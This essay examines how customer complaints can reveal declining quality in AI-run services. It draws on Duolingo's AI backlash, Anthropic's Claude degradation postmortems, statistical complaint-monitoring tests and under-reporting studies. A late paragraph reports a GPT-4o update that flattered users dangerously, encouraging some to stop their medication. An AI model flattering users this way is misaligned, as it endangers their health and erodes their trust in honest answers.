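Most of these figures come from Duolingo's shareholder letters, the latest being *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026). Those for the third quarter of 2025 come from Game Industry Library's summary of that quarter's letter. The user and subscriber counts for the fourth quarter of 2025 are from Rallies' *Duolingo Cuts 2026 Revenue Forecast, Launches $400M Buyback After DAU Surge*, and that quarter's revenue is calculated from the annual growth rates in the company's forecasts. The last row is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), which has no subscriber count. Duolingo counts its own users, and no outside party checks the count.

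The memo falls in the second row. In the letter for that quarter, Duolingo called growth of 40 percent "in line with our expectations" and did not mention the backlash. But von Ahn told investors on 6 August that growth had come in towards the low end of what the company expected "because I said some stuff about AI" without enough context. The dip was mainly among younger people in the United States and Canada, and he believed it was over.

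He gave no number, but we can make a rough estimate from the table. Duolingo had 34.1 million daily users in the second quarter of 2024, so each percentage point of growth over the following year was about 341,000 people. If the backlash reduced growth by five points, the company had about 1.7 million fewer daily users than it otherwise would have had. Five points would be a large reduction, given that the result was still within the company's expectations.

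Quarterly user growth also suggests that something went wrong that spring. Duolingo added 1.1 million daily users between the first and second quarters of 2025, compared with about 2.8 million between the same quarters of 2024 and 2.2 million in 2026.

Subscriber counts and revenue show no sign of a boycott in 2025, but both would have been slow to reflect one. Most subscriptions run for twelve months, and Duolingo spreads the revenue over that time. A user who paid in March 2025 and canceled in protest in May still counted as a subscriber until the following March. Bookings, the money customers commit in a given quarter, respond faster. Subscription bookings rose 45 percent in the quarter of the memo, but a price increase contributed to the rise and could have hidden some angry cancellations.

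### Why growth slowed

The protest is unlikely to explain the whole fall in Duolingo's daily user growth from 49 percent to 21 percent. Suppose it permanently drove away 1.7 million daily users. Had they stayed, growth in the first quarter of 2026 would still have been only about 25 percent, half the rate of a year earlier. To explain the rest of the fall, the protest would have had to keep deterring new users for months after it faded from the news.

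Growth had also begun to slow before the memo, from 59 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 49 percent in the first quarter of 2025. As a company gains users, it has to add more each year to keep growing at the same rate.

A marketing stunt may explain part of the weak second quarter. In February 2025 Duolingo pretended that its owl had died, and the "Dead Duo" campaign brought in so many people that the company still cited it a year later. Some of them would probably have joined in the spring anyway, and others presumably left once the campaign ended. Both effects would make the second quarter look weak beside the first, even without von Ahn's memo.

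Duolingo may also have lost users because of how it responded to the protest. To calm people down, it stopped posting its edgier jokes, which had been some of its best advertising. The backlash could therefore have kept away people who had never heard of the memo, simply because they didn't see a funny owl video that June.

Duolingo later preferred another explanation for its slower growth. For years it had pushed free users to subscribe by showing them more advertisements and offers. In its letter for the last quarter of 2025, Duolingo wrote that this "extra friction" was part of the reason growth had slowed. It decided to ease off, at an estimated cost of more than $50 million in bookings for 2026, which suggests it took the explanation seriously. Its earlier test results don't fit perfectly, because in 2025 it had reported that Energy, a new limit on how much free users can do, increased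 daily use. But a short test could easily miss an annoyance that builds up over months.

Growth then rose to 23 percent and later 29 percent, while Duolingo was publishing AI-made lessons faster than ever. The company credits product changes, marketing and a one-time offer in June 2026 to restore users' longest lost streak of daily practice, which 15.4 million people accepted. Partnerships with two mobile games helped in the third quarter. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed, but users' dislike of AI was evidently not strong enough to keep growth from rising.

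Von Ahn's two explanations have different implications for investors, because a backlash over a badly worded memo is temporary, whereas friction is a fault in how the company makes money. Several groups of shareholders have since sued Duolingo, alleging misleading statements about user growth, according to 24/7 Wall St. Their claims are unproven, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on what a chief executive said on one call. My best estimate from the figures is a real but small effect of well under two million users, out of nearly 48 million, in one quarter.

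### Coca-Cola's Christmas trucks

Coca-Cola faced a similar protest in November 2024, when it released AI-made remakes of its 1995 Christmas advertisement, in which red trucks drive through the snow. The company was open about having used AI. Critics online, many of them artists and animators, called the remakes soulless and made fun of the trucks' wheels. A year later Coca-Cola ran a new AI-made version, and the critics objected again.

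Viewers on a test panel liked the advertisements much better. System1, an advertising research company, shows commercials to members of the public and asks what they feel while watching. The 2024 advertisement scored 5.9 stars, the maximum, and the 2025 one also scored at or near the top. System1 published these scores itself and sells the same tests to advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies to trust panels over comment sections.

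The panel has the advantage that its members did not volunteer out of anger. But the score is a weaker defense of AI than it looks. Earlier versions of the advertisement had also scored at or near the maximum, so the scale could not show whether people would have liked a new human-made film more. Much of the warmth presumably came from the trucks and the song, which people have known since the 1990s. And System1 measured how viewers felt about a minute of film, which they could enjoy while still thinking that Coca-Cola should have paid animators to make it.

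The critics were judging a decision they knew about, and the panel was judging what was on the screen, so the two don't contradict each other.

### Whether the critics speak for customers

Willison, writing four days after von Ahn's second post, had trouble telling whether the protest threatened Duolingo's business or came from "a loud minority". A very small share of a large user base can post a great many complaints. If 1 percent of Duolingo's daily users had quit in protest and each had left one comment, the company would have received 477,000 comments. Its annual growth that quarter would have fallen by 1.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

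Many of the commenters may not have been customers. People follow Duolingo on TikTok for its owl mascot, and followers who never open the app can still demand that the company use human workers. The best evidence that some critics used the app and left is von Ahn's remark that the dip was mainly among young North Americans, since that is roughly the group one would expect to find in the comments. His remark is also evidence that these critics were unlike the rest of the users, most of whom live elsewhere and carried on with their lessons.

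Coca-Cola's critics are even harder to connect to customers. People see the advertisement for free, so someone who hates it gives up nothing by complaining, and the drink they buy is no worse. A change in Christmas sales would be weak evidence of customers' reaction, because prices, weather and promotions also affect sales.

The critics could still be right, because whether a company should drop its contractors is a moral question that doesn't depend on how many subscribers care. But a manager who wants to know whether customers will leave learns more from renewals, broken down by age and country, than from the number of angry comments.

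### Disapproval of a known decision

Von Ahn's memo told Duolingo's users that AI was making the lessons and gave them a cause for any fault they found, so they did not have to notice the change themselves. That covered the second and third of the five steps from a change to a consequence. The users only had to complain, and they could do it where the company was certain to look. The company answered them in less than four weeks.

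A backlash like this is close to a disclosure penalty for a whole company. It shows how much people disapprove of a decision once they know about it, but not how many would have found out on their own. The months before the memo suggest that few would have, since Duolingo was already publishing AI-made lessons while its user base grew by almost half in a year.

The size of a protest doesn't reliably indicate how much AI is in the product either. When users deleted the app in protest in May 2025, Duolingo was publishing about 7,100 units a quarter. By early 2026 it was publishing almost three times as many, but it had made no new announcement like the one that prompted the protest.

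Other executives could conclude from this that they should keep quiet about their use of AI. If von Ahn had sent his memo to staff without posting it on LinkedIn, and nobody had leaked it, learners would have received the same lessons, and most would have had nothing to protest about.

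## Turning scattered complaints into a warning

Duolingo's critics were all reacting to one memo, so the company could hardly miss them. When answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, got worse in August 2025, there was no announcement, and users complained separately about different symptoms. For several weeks, Anthropic did not know whether anything was wrong. No AI replaced human work in this case, but Anthropic later found and published the causes, so the complaints can be compared with what had happened.

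### Three faults at once

The first complaints, in early August, looked like the ordinary ups and downs of user feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company began to investigate late in the month, when the reports became more frequent and didn't stop. Sam McAllister, who wrote the postmortem, attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run Claude:

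- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's models, went to servers meant for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this happened to about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16 percent at its peak two days later.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into computer code.
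- At about the same time, new code exposed an old fault in the software that chooses each next word. Claude gives every possible next word a probability and picks from the likeliest, but the software sometimes dropped the likeliest word of all.

About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one programmer could get repeated bad responses while a colleague noticed nothing. The routing fault barely affected customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service. The word-choosing fault came and went, so a request could fail and then succeed a minute later. Users therefore sent Anthropic reports that seemed to contradict one another, though many were accurate.

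Anthropic's own tests did not pick up the decline. McAllister says the tests weren't sensitive enough and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody connected the two immediately, and the company had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes to its systems.

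Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began. In *Model output quality* (2025), a page of updates on the incident, Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it find and isolate the bugs. Complaints worked as a check in this case, but slowly, and only because people described what they had seen. Users were less reliable about causes. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which suggests that many people suspected it did.

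### A second decline, and one that nobody confirmed

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a similar decline in the spring of 2026 to three changes to its products. On 4 March the company reduced how long Claude reasoned by default, because long reasoning had made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it tried to save users money by clearing Claude's earlier reasoning once when they came back after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it was doing something. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, and later found through a broader set of tests that this had lowered one measure of performance by about 3 percent.

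Anthropic had reversed all three by 20 April. It had begun looking into complaints in early March, but again had trouble telling them from normal variation. Its tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first, and many employees were using a different version of the program from the one customers had. The company credited the users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

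Users who suspected a deliberate cut were partly right this time. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made answers slightly less intelligent, and it had accepted that in exchange for speed. It told users in a message inside the program, but most kept the new setting. The other two declines were accidents. InfoQ (2026) cites a report in *Fortune* that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong. Customers who get that sort of answer have little reason to report a problem again.

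Investigating such complaints doesn't always reveal a fault. In 2024, users said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse. Anthropic's Alex Albert replied that the company had not changed the model and that an investigation did "not show any widespread issues", according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. Perhaps the novelty had worn off and users had started to notice faults the model had always had. But the company's tests missed real declines in both 2025 and 2026, so its failure to find widespread issues in 2024 is weaker evidence than it must have seemed at the time.

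### How large a rise has to be

Part of Anthropic's difficulty was statistical. Any large company receives complaints all the time, and a decline in quality only adds to them.

Suppose a company with 100,000 customers gets 1,000 complaints in an ordinary month. It replaces its support staff with AI, and the service gets worse. One customer in ten notices, one in twenty of those complains, and one in five of the complainers names AI as the cause. The table compares this company with an otherwise identical one that has 1,000 customers.

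| | 100,000 customers | 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the decline | 10,000 | 100 |
| Complain about it | 500 | 5 |
| Name AI | 100 | 1 |
| Usual complaints per month | 1,000 | 10 |
| Typical variation by chance | about 32 | about 3 |

The last row assumes that customers complain independently and that nothing else changes. The monthly count then typically varies by about its square root. For the large company, 500 extra complaints is almost 16 times the typical variation, far too many to be plausibly due to chance. The small company gets 15 complaints instead of 10, but chance alone would produce a month at least that bad about once a year. Under these assumptions, a company needs about 3,600 customers for the rise to reach three times the typical variation, a common alarm threshold.

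Real complaint counts vary more than this, because parcels arrive late in December, prices go up, and a billing error can annoy thousands of people on the same day. If such events move the large company's count by 30 percent in a typical month, the 500 extra complaints are less than twice the usual variation, and a month that bad would occur every couple of years even with no decline in service. More customers don't help much, because a price rise can annoy a million people as easily as a thousand. The company would do better to compare December with the previous December, or to exclude complaints about parcels.

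The company could also count only the complaints that mention AI. A rise from ten a month to 110 would be easy to notice, but a similar rise can happen without any decline in service. Suppose a newspaper reveals that the company uses AI, and 100 of the 1,000 people who would have complained anyway now blame AI for whatever went wrong. The company could detect this from the total, which would stay at 1,000 instead of rising to 1,500, unless the story also prompted complaints from people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Von Ahn's memo evidently did that at Duolingo.

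An analyst who checks every month also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If chance alone triggers one in one month out of twenty, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent. A regulator using the same threshold to watch 1,000 companies would get about 50 false alarms every month, probably far more than the number of real declines.

### Testing complaints as they arrive

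Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that an analyst can check after every complaint without accumulating false alarms. It measures whether any group of people makes up a larger share of the complaints than of the system's users, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many complaints are usual in a month.

An invented case shows how this would work for substitution. A company gives its AI support agent to 20 percent of its customers, and the rest still deal with people. If both kinds of service are equally good, and both groups complain equally readily, about 20 percent of complaints should come from the AI group. The analyst picks a factor, called β, for how much overrepresentation would be worrying. With β at 1.5, the test has to decide between two hypotheses:

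- the AI group's share of complaints is below 1.5 × 20 percent, or 30 percent (the null hypothesis)
- its share is above 30 percent

One version of the test works like a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. She starts with one dollar and stakes some of her money on each new complaint coming from the AI group. After each complaint, her money changes as follows:

new amount = old amount × (1 + λ × (x − 0.30))

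Here x is 1 if the complaint came from the AI group and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, a complaint from the AI group multiplies her money by 1.35, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.85. If exactly 30 percent of complaints come from the AI group, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85, which is 1, so the bet is fair and she should not expect to make money. If the true share is 40 percent, her money tends to grow by about 2.3 percent per complaint and reaches 20 dollars after roughly 130 complaints. If the share is 50 percent, it takes about 44 complaints.

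The 20-dollar threshold comes from a theorem about fair games. A gambler with no advantage has at most a one in twenty chance of multiplying her money by 20, however long she plays and however often she counts it. The analyst can therefore check the total after each complaint and still have at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm over the whole test. To watch ten groups at once, she raises the threshold to 200 dollars, which in the 40 percent case means waiting for about 235 complaints instead of 130. Dai and colleagues also adjust λ as the evidence comes in, so the analyst doesn't have to guess a good bet in advance.

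An alarm shows only that the AI group is overrepresented among complaints. To conclude that its members have worse experiences, the analyst needs an assumption about who complains. By Dai and colleagues' formula, if a group files at most b times as many reports per harmful experience as the whole population, and its share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, then its members suffer harm at least β ÷ b times as often as the average person. In the invented case, if AI customers complain at most 1.25 times as readily, they have bad experiences at least 1.5 ÷ 1.25, or 1.2, times as often as average. If they might complain 1.5 times as readily, the result is 1, and the alarm doesn't show that their experiences are worse.

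That assumption would be hard to defend for AI. Customers might complain more if a label tells them the agent is a machine, because it gives them something to blame, but they might complain less if the bot itself receives the complaints about it. Nobody can work out the value of b from the complaints.

### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports to VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. Doctors discovered in 2021 that Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. The researchers fed the myocarditis reports into the test in order of arrival and used it to monitor 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A simpler version flagged the men after only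 34 reports, but its protection against false alarms is approximate.

This result is impressive and comes from real reports, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for. They suggest that cases doctors published in early 2021 could have pointed an analyst to myocarditis. Someone monitoring an AI service might have no such hint about which kind of mistake to count.

The mortgage example uses real decisions by three large American lenders on applications from 2019, a year in which journalists had found racial disparities in approvals. The researchers simulated the reports under three assumptions about which rejected applicants would complain, then used the test to look for groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. With β at 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after an average of about 400 to 640 reports. The actual rate of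 such refusals in the groups it flagged was 1.65 to 1.70 times the average.

Raising β to 1.8 made the test much slower. It needed more than 16,000 reports even under the most favorable assumption about who complains. In one of the simulations where people with weak finances complained most, the quicker approximate version raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average rate of unfair refusals. The alarm was correct that these people were overrepresented among complainers, but it was nearly useless for identifying who had been unfairly refused.

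If a company moves every customer to AI on the same day and they all suffer equally, the test will also miss the harm, because no group will be overrepresented. The test has groups to compare if the company introduces AI in stages, or uses it only in some regions or for some products. In the Claude case, an analyst could have grouped complaints by model and by the service through which people reached it. The routing fault affected Sonnet 4 far more on Anthropic's own servers than on other companies' clouds, so that grouping might have exposed the fault in August.

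### Side effects that nobody reports

In the invented company, 5 percent of the customers who noticed a problem complained. Official systems for reporting drug side effects pick up about the same share. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the authorities. In the median study, 94 percent had not reached them.

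Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85 percent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that destroys the skin and can kill. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4 percent appeared in the national reporting system. Yet at one Australian hospital, 71.6 percent of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. The comparison with a support desk is loose, since most of those who fail to report such cases are presumably busy doctors, not indifferent customers. But if doctors often don't report a life-threatening reaction, a company shouldn't conclude from a month with few complaints that its AI is giving good answers.

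A warning system can work even when only a small share of harmed people report, as long as that share is stable. If it stays at 6 percent, twice as much harm produces twice as many reports. But if a news story raised it from 6 to 12 percent, reports would also double, with no additional harm.

It is also hard to estimate the number of people affected from reports. In the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates, between 82 and 98 percent of reactions went unreported, so 100 reports could represent from about 560 to 5,000 cases. An analyst can reasonably use reports to decide where to look, but not to say how bad the problem is.

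### Yelp reviews and dirty kitchens

Health departments in several American cities, including New York and Chicago, have searched Yelp or Twitter for words like "sick" and "vomit" to decide which restaurants to inspect. Researchers have tested this method against inspection results. Using customers' complaints about AI to decide which companies to examine would be similar.

*Where Not to Eat?* (Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2013) matched 152,000 Yelp reviews of 1,756 Seattle restaurants with about 13,000 inspections. Its model used the words in the reviews to tell restaurants with severe violations from those with none, and was right more than 82 percent of the time. Predictions based on a restaurant's earlier inspections were right 72 percent of the time. Words such as "gross" and "sticky" pointed to a dirty restaurant. The finding was widely reported, and Yelp's chief executive later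 suggested that online reviews could outdo official measures of healthcare quality.

Six years later, *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) showed that the 82 percent came from an unusually easy version of the task. Kang and colleagues had used only 612 of the 13,000 inspections, half with very bad scores and half with perfect ones, and left out everything in between. They also took the perfect half from the top of a list sorted by restaurant, so the same restaurants appeared repeatedly and the model could score well by learning their names.

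When Altenburger and Ho chose the clean restaurants at random, the accuracy of the review words fell from 83 to 69 percent, slightly below the 71 percent for inspection history. Across all 13,000 inspections, the reviews scored 62 percent and inspection history 67 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50 percent. They then predicted the exact inspection score from everything the health department already knew, and adding the Yelp data did not improve the predictions.

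This seriously weakens the claim that reviews help inspectors, but it applies less to AI. Seattle's health department visits each restaurant once or twice a year, so it already has a good idea of which kitchens are dirty. When Altenburger and Ho's model had no other information, the review text reduced its error by about 5 percent. No authority routinely inspects AI-written lessons or support chats, so complaints would be almost the only information available. They would still be a weak guide, and probably weakest for credence qualities, because a diner who can smell a dirty restroom still doesn't see whether the cook washes his hands.

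Reviews also come from some neighborhoods more than others. Around Seattle, people use Yelp more in areas with fewer minority residents, more education and less unemployment. Inspectors who followed the reviews could focus most on restaurants in areas where people already have the most influence. The fire-alarm oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz favored has the same weakness if some people are much more likely to complain than others.

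### Fake complaints and organized ones

Complaints can also be false. The small company in the table got five extra complaints from a real decline, but a competitor with five email accounts could produce the same rise. Faking 500 complaints used to take a lot of work, but a chatbot can now write them quickly, each with different wording and a different plausible story.

Gradual tests are no safer. The gambler in the earlier example assumes that complaints arrive independently, but a campaign delivers them in a bunch. Ten complaints in a row from the AI group would turn her dollar into 20 and set off the alarm. Dai and colleagues allow for some false reports in a second formula, which puts a lower limit on the share of a group that has been harmed:

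share harmed ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

Here t and f are the rates at which harmed and unharmed members of the group file reports, each divided by the average reporting rate for everyone. If β is 1.5, t is 2 and f is 1, at least half the group has been harmed. If a campaign raises f to 1.5, that minimum drops to zero, and the reports no longer prove that anyone was harmed.

Companies can also hide genuine complaints among fake praise. Kang and colleagues found that restaurants with bad inspection scores tended to have more reviews that looked deceptive. The link was weak, and their software for detecting fake reviews classified only about four in five test examples correctly. But when they removed reviews whose ratings were far from a restaurant's average, the remaining reviews matched the inspection scores somewhat better.

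To sort real complaints from fake ones, it makes more sense to check whether each complainer is a customer and whether the company's records contain the transaction than to use an AI-text detector. Many honest customers use a chatbot to write to a company, especially in a second language, and people can write false complaints without one. Identical wording isn't proof of fraud either, since a consumer group may give its members a template for a grievance they share. Specific claims also help, as they did with the corroborated suspicions in book reviews. A hundred complaints that each give the date of a chat and the wrong answer received are much harder to invent than a hundred that say the service has got worse.

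Organized complaints from real customers deserve a different response. If a thousand people write in because someone in a popular video told them to, their complaints are not a thousand independent observations. An analyst should not treat the spike as a measurement of quality, but the complaints may still be right.

### Who holds the complaints

Checking a complaint against a transaction requires the company's records, as does nearly every other step in these methods. The test for overrepresentation, for example, depends on the share of customers the AI serves, which outsiders usually don't know.

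*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of organization that could keep a complaint database. The company that runs the AI knows what it changed and when, and can fix a fault directly, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, has little information beyond the reports, but it can apply pressure through the press or the courts. An organization that buys and uses the AI falls between the two, such as a hospital whose doctors report errors in software that writes up their appointments. The hospital doesn't own the software, but it has leverage that few individual customers have, because the supplier wants to keep the contract.

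How the keeper uses the reports matters as much as who the keeper is. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, and many customers get an answer this way. But Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action that came from looking at the complaints together, even though academics have found troubling patterns in them. The staff behind VAERS instead look for side effects that turn up more often than expected, and a single report matters mainly as part of the count. The China Consumers Association noted a rise in complaints about AI service, but without a published count of those complaints, outsiders can't look for patterns in them or check whether they are more frequent than expected.

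Social media sometimes shows by accident how widely a complaint is shared. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them to a dangerous degree, even encouraging some to stop taking their medication. Posts about it spread across Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues think the likes and reposts served as a rough tally, which showed that many people had the same problem. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Magazines and newspapers covered these stories, but the coverage did not lead to a comparable public response from OpenAI. The researchers admit that this problem was also harder to fix than the flattery, which OpenAI could end by restoring the previous version.

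A wrong answer about a transfer fee doesn't make a funny screenshot the way flattery does, but outsiders can also collect reports on purpose. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of those videos. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. A project called FairFare gathered pay records from rideshare drivers, and its figures helped bring about legislation. Both projects collected records from the people affected, so the organizers didn't have to rely on the company's account.

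### What to check once the alarm sounds

An inspector who gets an alarm, whether she works for the company or for a regulator, should first check whether the number of complaints could have risen without any change in service. The company may have gained customers, added a complaint button or begun to file phone calls and emails together. She should also remove duplicates and confirm that the people complaining are customers.

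Next she needs the date the rise began and a list of everything that changed around then, including prices, suppliers, news coverage and seemingly routine technical work. Anthropic had both on 29 August 2025 but didn't connect them. The list should also cover staffing, because payroll records and contracts with outside agencies can establish that AI replaced someone, which complaints can't.

She then has to measure quality without relying on complaints. She can draw a random sample of the company's answers from before and after the change and have people who know the subject grade them without knowing which period each came from. With 400 answers from each period, a rise in serious errors from 5 to 10 percent would mean about 40 errors instead of 20, and chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. The sample also includes mistakes that customers could not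 have recognized, such as a wrong explanation of a policy, and shows roughly how many people were harmed but didn't complain.

The answers have to come from the service that customers use, not from a separate version like the one many Anthropic employees had. If the inspector's sample shows no decline but people keep sending specific, reproducible examples, she should suspect that the sample missed the problem before she dismisses their complaints.

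Even a confirmed decline may not be due to AI. At Klarna, outsourcing may have been partly to blame. The most direct test is to return some randomly chosen customers to the old arrangement and grade the answers they receive too. If they get fewer wrong answers than everyone else, the change to AI is the likely cause. If they get just as many, the company should look at what else it changed that month.
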